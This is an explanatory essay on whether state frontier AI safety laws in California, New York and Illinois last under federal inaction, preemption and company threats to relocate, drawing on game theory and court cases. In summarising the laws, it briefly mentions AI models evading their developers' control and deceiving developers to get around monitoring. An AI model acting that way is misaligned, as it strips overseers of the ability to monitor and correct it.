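# Whether state AI safety standards last under federal inaction and threats to relocate

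## What federal silence and a threat to relocate mean for a state safety law

US state AI safety laws regulate the companies building the most powerful AI models. California enacted the first in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws much like it. Congress has passed nothing comparable. States have been in this position before, restricting an activity they consider dangerous while the federal government leaves it alone and the affected companies threaten to move to another state. Whether such a law lasts depends on what the companies can do about it and on what Congress and the courts do later.

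A hypothetical developer has its headquarters and most of its staff in San Francisco, has trained a very large model, and earns more than $500 million a year. California requires it to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. No federal statute imposes similar duties or forbids California to impose them. The company warns the legislature that it may leave the state. Legislators then want to know whether leaving would free the company from these duties and whether, if they keep the law, it will still have any effect in five years.

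Federal silence here means that Congress has passed no statute setting or forbidding standards for the activity a state law regulates, although the executive branch has acted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement as the main attempts to override state AI laws in the year to November 2026, "none of them a statute". The law firm BakerHostetler explains in *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 displaced no state requirement, because state laws stay in force until a challenger wins in court or Congress overrides them. Governors treat the lack of a federal statute as their reason to act. When Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, the Daily Herald quoted him as saying that Congress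 and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation". Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, still think that states may move faster.

### How a state rule ends

A state rule can end in five ways. The legislature can repeal it or weaken it by amendment. The officials responsible for it can decline to enforce it. A court can strike it down, and Congress can override it by statute.

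Amending a law and repealing it can be hard to tell apart in practice. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices. Colorado still has an AI law, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported.

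"Lasting" has to mean three separate things. A rule lasts on the books if it stays in force with its substance intact. It lasts as an obeyed rule if the companies it covers comply, and as an enforced rule if the state finds and penalizes breaches.

Compliance is the hardest of these to interpret. In the findings of SB 53, the California law that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, the legislature concedes that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks. A company that keeps publishing what it published before is complying with the law, but its behavior is weak evidence that the law changed anything.

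In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, so a law could remain in force but go unenforced if one attorney general had a change of mind. California also lets employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers bring their own cases.

### How Congress or a court can displace a state rule

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Its different forms have very different consequences for the San Francisco developer.

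Express preemption occurs when Congress writes into a statute that it displaces state law. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Implied preemption is displacement that a court infers, either because federal law fills the whole field or because it conflicts with the state rule. The Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July 2026 under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". (EPIC replied that the Commission has no power to preempt state law.)

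Floor preemption sets a federal minimum that overrides weaker state rules but allows stricter ones. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, released an outline in November 2026 that would turn Section 9(b) into such a floor.

Ceiling preemption displaces stricter state rules too. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

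If federal law sets only a floor, a stricter California duty survives and the developer gains little from federal action. A federal ceiling would remove that duty without the developer having to relocate. A floor, however, requires someone to decide which state rules are stricter than the federal ones. This is easy for deadlines, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days, but much harder when one law demands an outside audit and the other demands fuller publication.

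Preemption requires a federal law that displaces the state one, but the dormant Commerce Clause applies even when Congress has not legislated. It bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it unduly, which makes it the natural basis for challenging a state law during federal silence. BakerHostetler reports that the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force, which Attorney General Pam Bondi launched in January 2026, has instructions to challenge state AI laws on this ground.

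Under Section 5, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A federal agency could therefore use a contract to exempt a particular company from parts of the act without a vote in Congress. If a court invalidates one provision, the rest remains in force.

All three laws also let a developer satisfy a state duty by meeting a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent, once the state has designated that standard. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reporting. In Illinois, it can apply to the whole act, but only if the federal standard includes independent audits. These clauses let federal standards replace state requirements while keeping roughly the same level of protection, and unlike preemption, they leave that decision to the state.

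### Four ways to leave

"We may leave" can mean at least four things, and people on both sides of these debates tend to run them together.

A company can relocate its headquarters or staff. It can keep its present offices but put new facilities, such as a data center, in another state. It can reincorporate, which moves only its legal home. Or it can stop offering its product to the state's residents (product withdrawal).

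The effect of each of these depends on how the state wrote its rule. A rule tied to sales binds any firm that offers its product in the state, wherever the firm is based. If California required a safety report before anyone offered a model to Californians, a firm that moved to Texas or built a new data center there would still need the report. It could avoid the requirement only by giving up the California market.

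A rule tied to location applies only to what happens inside the state. If California banned training runs above a certain size within its borders, a company could run them in Texas and still sell to Californians. A company that relocates escapes the ban if the regulated activity moves along with its people. If it builds new facilities elsewhere, the ban doesn't cover those facilities, but it still covers anything running in California. Withdrawing from the California market doesn't help, because the company would still be training in the state.

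A company can't escape rules based on where it trains its models or where it sells them by reincorporating in another state, because it still trains in the same buildings and sells to the same customers.

Industry representatives do raise the possibility of withdrawal. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued in December 2026 that inconsistent state requirements could lead some services to pull out of states where compliance becomes too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But he was talking about costs that weigh most on smaller businesses, while the three frontier laws put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

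### What the three laws require

The state laws share most of their wording. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state-level model for regulating frontier developers. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended in March 2026, closely tracks California's law.

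All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who trains or begins to train one is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

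Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, covering details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it secures its unreleased models and when it uses outside evaluators. They must review the framework every year and, if they change it materially, publish a justification within 30 days. Their transparency reports must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state a summary, every three months by default, of the risks from using their own models internally.

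A critical safety incident is defined narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) counts only if it results in death or injury. Only one category requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The table shows where the laws differ. It draws on the enacted California text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

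| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
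| Further duties | Whistleblower protection | Ownership and contact statement every two years; share of the office's costs | Whistleblower protection; yearly statement and fee; yearly independent audit |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |
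| Required link to the state | None in the text | Development, deployment or operation there, even in part | The same, but only for the yearly statement and fee |

California's start date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), since the bill's text does not give one. For New York, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the original signing to December 19, 2025, and the final amendment to March 27, 2026. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois's audit duty will therefore take effect about a year and a half after the signing.

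The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer at the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue, although fines for repeated violations would add up. The main penalty sections in all three states apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has duties under these laws, but those sections set no fine for breaching them.

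None of the three laws bans a dangerous model. A developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalize it for breaking the commitments it made there. SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes, according to *What They Are Saying*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author. The closest the laws come to a prohibition is in New York and Illinois, where a large developer may not operate without a current statement on file. When the lawmakers behind the laws wanted companies to slow down after OpenAI unveiled its GPT-6 Astra model, they called on the companies to agree on a pace among themselves, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, also from Wiener's office.

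### Where a company has to be for the laws to apply

New York has the clearest scope clause. Section 1425 limits the act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Lawyers at Morrison Foerster give the clause the same plain reading in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Any one of these activities is enough. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, so a San Francisco developer comes under the law once it offers its model to New Yorkers, even if it has no office in the state. To avoid the law, a company would have to stop serving New York customers and keep all of the model's development and operation outside the state. The act does not define "operating" or "in part", so companies could dispute whether having a few engineers in a Manhattan office is enough to bring a model under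 the law.

Illinois has no general scope clause. Section 18 requires a yearly statement from any large developer that wants to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in Illinois, whether "in whole or in part". The sections on frameworks, audits and incident reports contain no such condition.

SB 53 has no territorial scope clause and does not require the training, the customers or the company to be in California. Its duties fall on "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". Read literally, that covers a developer in Austin or London as much as one in San Francisco. A court may well read it more narrowly, because the Constitution limits how far a state may regulate conduct outside its borders. But a company that trains its model in San Francisco and then moves to Austin is still a person who has trained a frontier model. If staff left the state, the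 whistleblower rules, which are in California's Labor Code, would probably be weakened most.

None of the three laws uses "doing business" in the state as its test of coverage. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, can't supply a test either. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter version of SB 53, but its text was different, so a claim about which companies it would have covered does not show which companies SB 53 covers.

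The San Francisco company's warning is therefore odd. A threat is credible if the firm would gain by carrying it out after the state refused to yield. As these laws are worded, moving the headquarters to Austin would not clearly free the company from any publication or reporting duty, and it would still have to pay for the move. It might gain from lower taxes or cheaper power, but repealing California's safety law would not remove those attractions. A threat to build the next data center elsewhere is easier to believe, because the company has to choose a site anyway and can skip California at little extra cost. That would take jobs and tax revenue from the state, which may be enough to frighten a legislator, but the company would owe California the same reports as before.

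## What theories of competition between states predict

Legislators who hear that a company may leave usually imagine that states will compete for employers by weakening their rules, and that the strict state will lose. Lawyers and economists call this a race to the bottom. A rival theory, the California effect, predicts that the strict state's rules will spread to other states. Either can be right, depending largely on whether a company can escape a rule by moving.

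### The race to the bottom as a game

The idea of a race to the bottom entered American law through corporate charters. Justice Louis Brandeis complained in a 1933 dissent that states competing to charter companies were racing to loosen their rules. In 1974 the law professor William Cary accused Delaware, which earns fees by chartering companies based elsewhere, of leading the race at shareholders' expense. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors pay less for shares in badly governed companies, so competition for charters should improve the rules. Environmental lawyers had the same argument about factories. In 1996 the law professor Peter Swire described a race in which, to attract industry, states lower their environmental standards too far.

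In *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (1997), Richard Revesz doubts that such races are common but explains their logic as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. The invented scores below combine safety and jobs, and a higher score is better for a state's residents.

| | State B keeps its strict rule | State B weakens its rule |
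|---|---|---|
| State A keeps its strict rule | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| State A weakens its rule | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If State B keeps its rule strict, State A can raise its score from 3 to 4 by weakening its own, because companies move in. If B weakens its rule, A scores 2 if it does the same and keeps its employers, but 1 if it stays strict. B faces the same choice, so both states weaken their rules and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by staying strict. A federal minimum standard would solve the problem by preventing either state from weakening its rule first.

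The payoffs of 4 and 1 depend on companies moving. If state A's rule applies to any company that sells there, a company that moves to state B but keeps selling in A still has the same duties, so B attracts no companies by weakening its own rule. B would lose some protection and gain no jobs, so it has no reason to undercut A.

The outcome of the game also depends on what legislators believe. Replying to his critics in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, Revesz (1997) imagines two prisoners who think the prison term for staying silent while the other confesses is four years, when it is really six. Confessing is then no longer the best choice in every case, and their mistake can leave them better off. For state A, the equivalent of that prison term is the score of 1 for staying strict alone. If A's legislators thought the score was 2.5, they would keep their rule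 even after B had weakened its own. A company that threatens to leave is trying to convince them that the score is 1.

### When competition produces good rules

*Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) presents a model in which competition between states does no harm. Each jurisdiction sets a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. A looser limit attracts capital, which raises workers' productivity and wages, but residents breathe dirtier air.

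Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tighter limit would cost each worker $200 a year in wages and that each worker values the cleaner air at $250. The workers vote for it. Tightening the limit further would cost each of them another $300 but bring benefits they value at only another $220, so they stop. Because the lost wages are also the whole cost to society, the residents have chosen the limit that is best for everyone. They also tax capital just enough to cover the public services that businesses use. A higher tax would drive away capital and cost more in wages than it raised, while a subsidy would cost more than the extra wages it brought.

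The result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that capital moves freely, while workers don't move at all, have identical tastes and skills, and all have jobs. It also assumes that every jurisdiction makes the same product for a national market, with perfect competition and no advantage to producing on a larger scale, and that no pollution crosses a border. If a state taxes capital above the cost of services, it will loosen its standards too far, because each new plant brings in extra revenue. If it subsidizes capital, its standards will be too strict.

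Frontier AI violates several of these assumptions. Training a model has a huge fixed cost, so scale matters, and only a handful of companies do it. Revesz accepts that a company with market power can extract rules that are too lax, and that a state with market power can impose rules that are too strict. Both California and the developers have some market power, since most of the major developers operate in the state.

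The assumption about borders fails most seriously. About one American in nine lives in California. If a California developer's model helped someone release a pathogen that killed people evenly across the country, roughly eight-ninths of the American deaths would be in other states, while the jobs lost by regulating the developer would be mostly in California. A legislature that considered only its own residents would regulate too little even if no company could move. Revesz treats this problem as separate from the race to the bottom, and considers it a sound reason for federal action when states can't bargain with one another. The Oates and Schwab model therefore gives little reason to expect states to regulate catastrophic risk adequately.

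### Revesz and his critics

Revesz first attacked the race-to-the-bottom argument in 1992. He says that a state sells firms the right to locate there, with its taxes and regulations as the price. He argues that people usually welcome competition between sellers, so anyone who thinks this market is different should explain why. He grants that states sometimes behave strategically, but finds that this can make rules too strict as easily as too lax. If rules are too strict, the remedy would be a federal ceiling, and a federal floor would make the problem worse.

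He also doubts that a federal floor would end such a race, if one existed. Suppose one state has weak pollution rules and strong worker safety rules, another has the reverse, and industry is content with both. Congress then imposes strong pollution rules everywhere. This raises costs in the first state, so it weakens its worker safety rules to keep its factories. Similarly, states that could no longer compete on AI safety rules could still offer tax breaks or cheap power.

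Daniel Esty objected that states don't behave like small sellers who take the market price as given, because they know that a slightly looser standard might attract a factory. Kirsten Engel surveyed people involved in setting state environmental standards and found that a substantial minority of states relax them to attract companies. Since other studies had found that these standards have little effect on where companies locate, she concluded that states were giving up protection and getting nothing in return.

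Revesz answered that the original standards might have been too strict, and that a small effect on location is still an effect. Both points are fair if the question is whether residents ended up worse off, but they matter less for whether a state rule lasts. Engel's survey suggests that some states give in even when few companies would have moved, so a mostly empty threat to relocate can be enough to undo a rule.

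### The opposite prediction: the strict rule spreads

David Vogel described the California effect in 1995. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford 2014) explains that companies that want to sell in California have to meet its standards, and that it is often cheaper to make everything to the strict standard than to run two production lines. Anu Bradford applied the idea to the European Union and called it the Brussels effect. She gives five conditions for one jurisdiction's rules to spread. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and a preference for strict ones. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move, and companies must find it impossible or too expensive to follow different standards in different places.

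A large market matters because companies can give up a small one. European recycling rules for cars barely affected American carmakers, which sold almost nothing in Europe, but changed what Korean and Japanese manufacturers made. California is clearly large enough if its AI law applies to anyone selling there. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) asserts that the state's AI laws apply according to where users live. That is too confident for SB 53, which has no territorial scope clause. JD Supra, a legal news service, says only that the state will probably apply the law to companies selling there. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that most major AI companies operate in the state, which is another reason to expect a national standard. That reason would weaken if the companies left, but they would still have customers in California.

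Enforcement gives less reason for optimism. SB 53 lets California fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation but gives it no power to take a model off the market. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) point out in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that European data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of annual turnover. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that would be $20 million. Even large fines are not enough if the regulator can't keep up with its cases. They cite a 2021 complaint by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland's data regulator were still unresolved, although the regulator's budget had grown considerably.

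States show only some preference for strict rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. If California requires what the large developers already do, its law will spread easily but change little. The later laws are stricter in places, such as New York's 72-hour deadline and Illinois's outside audits. Bradford expects a company that can't separate its markets to follow the strictest part of each law, and so to follow a combination of rules that no single government required.

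Bradford's condition about movement is close to the distinction between rules tied to sales and rules tied to location. Consumers tend to stay where they are, while a shipping company can choose which country's flag its ships fly. Similarly, an AI developer can train its next model in Texas but can't move its Californian customers there.

### Whether a developer could make a separate model for California

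Companies can follow different standards in different places when it is cheap to separate their products or operations by market. Bradford's examples include DVDs with regional codes and working hours that vary by country. Some mergers can't be separated this way. The EU blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell after the American authorities had cleared it, and the two companies couldn't merge in one market and stay apart in another.

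Making a separate version of a frontier model for one state is expensive if the state's rule affects training. If California required developers to leave certain virology papers out of the training data, a developer that wanted to keep them for users elsewhere would have to train and maintain two models. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking", and expect companies to avoid it by selling the compliant version more widely. The incentive to avoid a second training run is very strong when a run takes more than 10^26 operations.

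Later changes are much cheaper. A company can filter answers or switch off a feature for customers with Californian addresses. A rule about what a chatbot may tell Californians could therefore affect only users in California. It would do little against catastrophic risk, because someone who wanted help with a weapon could use the product from Nevada.

Most safety processes, like training, are hard to divide by state. A test of whether a model can help make a bioweapon has the same result in every state, and the developer has only one set of weights to protect from theft. Once a company publishes its safety framework online, people in every state can read it. Making a separate version of a model for California might create more work, because developers must publish disclosures before deploying a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, as Lawfare explains. But a company can send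 an incident report to California without sending one to Texas. Whistleblower protection, like most employment law, is also easy to confine to one state.

California could make separation harder still by allowing the sale of a model only if its developer had trained it in a certain way, wherever the training took place. The EU did something similar when it required airlines to buy emission permits for the whole flight from San Francisco to London, although only 9% of the emissions occurred in EU airspace. A developer could avoid such a rule only by giving up the Californian market, but the rule would also invite a constitutional challenge.

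Other governments may copy a rule as well. Bradford argues that companies already following a strict standard often lobby for it at home, so that their local competitors have to follow it too. New York's amendments followed SB 53, but the state was already considering its original bill before SB 53 became law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published three months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, mentions similar bills in New York and Illinois. An earlier California bill, the vetoed SB 1047, may still have influenced those bills.

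### What leaving would cost: an invented example

Suppose a developer makes $5 billion over five years from customers in California. Complying with the state's safety rule costs $150 million over the same period. Moving its offices and staff to Texas, which has no such rule, would cost $400 million. A ban on training in California would cost the company $3 billion if it stayed. The company keeps its Californian customers in every case, and the table shows what remains of the $5 billion.

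| California's rule | Profit if it stays | Profit if it moves | Effect of moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule tied to sales | $4.85 billion | $4.45 billion | Loses $400 million |
| Mild rule tied to location | $4.85 billion | $4.6 billion | Loses $250 million |
| Ban on training in the state | $2 billion | $4.6 billion | Gains $2.6 billion |

Under the rule tied to sales, the company would pay to move and still have to pay to comply. It could avoid compliance by withdrawing its product, but it would give up $5 billion to save $150 million. Under the mild rule tied to location, moving ends the compliance costs, but they are too small to justify the move. Moving would save money only if the rule cost more than $400 million.

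With the ban, leaving is clearly worthwhile for the company. If it could train in Texas while keeping its staff in San Francisco, it would pay less than $400 million and California would lose fewer jobs, but the state would still have failed to stop the training.

The comparison depends on the five-year horizon. At $30 million a year, the mild rule tied to location would take more than 13 years to cost as much as the move. If the company expected Congress to override the rule after three years, moving would save it only $90 million. A company that is confident of federal preemption therefore has less reason to leave, and its threats to leave should be less convincing.

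For a new facility the moving cost is zero, so even a mild rule tied to location might tip the choice of site.

### Why an empty threat can work

Legislators can't see the company's accounts, so they don't know that moving would cost $400 million, or whether the company has a cheaper plan. A company that would profit by leaving and one that would lose heavily can issue the same warning, because warnings cost almost nothing. Signing a long lease in Austin is better evidence, since a bluffing company would have to pay for it too.

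Even a small chance that a company will leave may persuade a legislator to drop a rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislator expects 10 units of political benefit from keeping the rule and 100 units of political damage if the company leaves. Dropping the rule is then the safer choice once the chance of departure exceeds 10%. The damage looks large because voters can see lost jobs and know whom to blame, whereas nobody can identify the people saved if the rule prevents a disaster.

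Threats about future growth are harder to test. A company can keep its headquarters in San Francisco and hire its next thousand people in Texas. Nobody will know how many of them it would otherwise have hired in California, so the company can't be caught bluffing. In a fast-growing industry, future jobs may also be worth more to the state than existing ones. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes SB 53 as California's attempt to set the national standard, but warns that the state's competitiveness could suffer depending on how the regulated companies respond.

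A company that threatens to leave a state over a bill but stays after it passes will find it harder to frighten legislators next time. It can limit the damage to its credibility by saying only that it "may" reconsider its plans, which commits it to nothing.

### Why a company might leave at a loss

A company might accept a loss in one state to discourage others from regulating. In the example, the company loses $400 million by leaving California when the rule is tied to sales. If its departure persuaded three other states to drop rules that would each have cost it another $150 million, it would save $450 million, for a net gain of $50 million.

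Leaving California to deter other states makes sense only if their rules would add substantially to the company's costs. If they copied California's rules, the company could reuse the same tests and documents, and each new law would add little expense. Leaving makes more sense when other states are considering something harsher, such as a ban. It also deters only states with something to lose, since a state where the company has no offices can regulate its sales without worrying that it will move out.

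The threat to relocate faces a further difficulty, which game theorists call the chain-store paradox. If everyone knows the company's costs of leaving and how many states might regulate it, the company has no reason to leave the last state at a loss, because no other state remains to be deterred. Legislators there know this and ignore the threat. Leaving the second-to-last state would then deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier state, back to California. The threat becomes credible again if legislators suspect that the company's costs of leaving are lower than they appear, or that its owner would leave out of anger.

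## What courts have held when Congress has not acted

A company that can't escape a state rule by moving can still challenge it in court. Companies in other industries have often argued that when the federal government leaves an activity alone, it intends the states to do the same. The Supreme Court has usually rejected this argument. Opponents of state laws do much better when they can point to a federal statute. They have none for frontier AI, so they have to rely on the Constitution, where their arguments about speech look stronger than those about commerce.

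### Inaction alone does not displace state law

The leading case on federal inaction is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freightliner Corp. v. Myrick* (1995). In two accidents in Georgia, 18-wheel trucks without antilock brakes braked suddenly and jackknifed into oncoming traffic. One crash left Ben Myrick paraplegic and brain damaged, and the other killed Grace Lindsey. Myrick and Lindsey's husband sued the manufacturers under state negligence law, arguing that the lack of antilock brakes made the trucks defective.

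The manufacturers replied that federal law already covered truck brakes. In the early 1970s, a federal agency had issued a standard that set stopping distances so short that trucks needed antilock brakes to meet them. But an appeals court suspended the standard in 1978 because the agency had failed to consider how often the devices broke down, and the agency had still not reinstated it. The manufacturers argued that the lack of a federal standard was itself a form of regulation and left no room for state law.

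Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the Court, disagreed. Congress had displaced state standards only while a federal standard was in effect, and none was. State law also did not conflict with federal law. A conflict exists if a company can't obey both, or if the state rule obstructs a federal purpose. The manufacturers could obey state law without breaking any federal rule, and the federal government had no policy on antilock brakes for a state to obstruct.

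*Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) involved a deliberate federal decision not to regulate, whereas in Myrick's case federal officials had tried to regulate and failed. Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a ski boat and died when the propeller hit her. Her husband sued the motor's maker in Illinois for selling it without a propeller guard. The Coast Guard, which sets federal boat safety standards, had decided in 1990 not to require guards, after an 18-month study. The study found that guards might prevent cuts but cause more blunt injuries, and that fitting them to every existing boat would cost far too much. The Illinois Supreme Court treated the decision as a federal ruling that no such requirement was appropriate, and threw out the suit.

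The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the Coast Guard had left the law on propeller guards "exactly the same as it had been" before the study. The Coast Guard had too little evidence to justify a national requirement, but it had not decided against state requirements.

Both cases involved injured people suing for damages, whereas the frontier AI laws are statutes that an attorney general enforces. This difference mattered in Sprietsma. Congress had barred states from enforcing boat equipment laws that were "not identical" to a federal regulation, and the husband's claim survived partly because the bar did not cover ordinary damages suits. In 1971 the Transportation Secretary assumed the bar would displace state boating laws even where no federal rule existed, so he exempted existing state laws the day after the president signed the act. The same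 clause in an AI statute could displace California's law before any federal agency wrote a rule. A clause like the one for trucks would leave California's law in place until a federal standard took effect.

### When a decision not to regulate does bind the states

Federal officials can sometimes displace state law by deciding that an activity needs no rule. In *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield* (1978), Washington State had banned oil tankers above 125,000 deadweight tons from Puget Sound. Congress had let the Transportation Secretary limit the size of tankers in particular waters, and the Coast Guard had written its own rules for the area without banning large ones. The Supreme Court struck down the state's limit because federal officials had in effect decided that no ban was appropriate. Thomas later distinguished the case from Myrick's, reasoning that in *Ray* Congress had meant to give federal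 officials all authority over the subject.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arkansas Electric Cooperative Corp. v. Arkansas Public Service Commission* (1983) is the usual source for the general form of this exception. A federal decision not to regulate can displace state law as fully as a regulation would, if it amounts to an authoritative finding that the activity is "best left unregulated". But Arkansas, which wanted to regulate the wholesale rates that a power cooperative charged its 17 member cooperatives, won the case. The federal power regulator had declined to set such rates because it thought it lacked jurisdiction, and it had never decided that they should go unregulated.

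An agency can also override states by deliberately giving companies a choice. The Transportation Department had let carmakers choose between airbags and other automatic restraints while it phased in a requirement for such restraints. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a state damages suit over a missing airbag would defeat that plan.

For an agency to preempt state AI safety standards, Congress would first have to give it authority over frontier models. The agency would then have to decide that states should not regulate these models, or adopt a plan that state rules would defeat. A White House announcement that it prefers light regulation meets neither condition.

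### California's halt on new nuclear plants

When Congress has reserved a field for the federal government, whether a state's ban survives can depend on why the state passed it. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until a state commission could find that the federal government had approved a proven method for permanently disposing of high-level waste. Two utilities sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act made the federal government the sole regulator of nuclear matters.

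In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld California's halt on building new nuclear plants. The Court held that the federal government controls radiation safety, while states decide whether they need a power plant and whether it makes economic sense. A halt based on fear of radiation would therefore have been invalid. But about 8,000 metric tons of spent fuel had already accumulated around the country, and a reactor that ran out of storage space might have to shut down, which made nuclear power a risky investment as well as a possible danger. The Court accepted the economic reason without investigating whether safety had been the legislators' real concern.

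Tarlock, in *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, approved of the result but criticized the Court for giving little guidance on preemption. His criticism is fair, because the same halt could be valid or void depending on the reason the state gave. The Court still avoids searching for hidden motives. In 2019 it upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining, an activity that federal nuclear law doesn't cover, and the lead opinion declined to examine whether the state's real concern was radiation.

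No federal statute reserves AI safety for the federal government. If California banned training runs above a certain size and gave catastrophic risk as its only reason, with no economic justification, federal law would not preempt the ban.

That would change if Congress gave a federal agency exclusive control over AI safety. Courts would then probably strike down a state ban based on catastrophic risk, though they would be more likely to uphold a halt on new data centers justified by strain on the power grid. States could not easily defend SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws on economic grounds, since the main duties in those laws concern catastrophic risk.

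### Agencies without the power to regulate

Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The Federal Communications Commission repealed its own rules in 2018 by reclassifying broadband as an "information service", a category over which it has little authority. It also ordered the states not to adopt rules of their own.

In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld most of the Federal Communications Commission's repeal of net neutrality rules but struck down its order barring states from adopting their own. The Commission had just declared that it lacked the power to impose such rules, and an agency that can't regulate an activity usually can't forbid states to regulate it.

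California had meanwhile passed its own net neutrality law. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), industry associations argued that the law conflicted with the Commission's policy of deregulation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, refused to block the law. In *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James* (2024), another appeals court upheld a New York law that required providers to offer broadband to low-income households for as little as $15 a month. The classification that providers had wanted, which freed them from federal rules, also removed their best defense against state rules.

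The 2026 Harvard Law Review essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* applies similar reasoning to the December 2025 executive order on state AI laws. The Justice Department's power to file lawsuits doesn't give it the power to make law, and agencies can displace state rules only with authority from Congress. The Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement on AI faces the same difficulty, although the Commission can at least cite a statute on deceptive practices.

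In 2026, New York lost a case in which its opponents could rely on a federal statute, the Clean Air Act. A federal district court in New York struck down the state's Climate Change Superfund Act, which sought to collect $75 billion from energy producers for lawful production between 2000 and 2024. West Virginia and 21 other states had brought the challenge. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reports that the court treated the Clean Air Act as the exclusive framework for regulating air pollution that crosses state lines.

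This was a trial court's ruling, so it doesn't bind other courts. But Congress wrote the Clean Air Act decades before New York moved to bill companies for climate damage, and a broad federal AI safety act could likewise displace state laws that nobody in Congress had considered.

### The pork case

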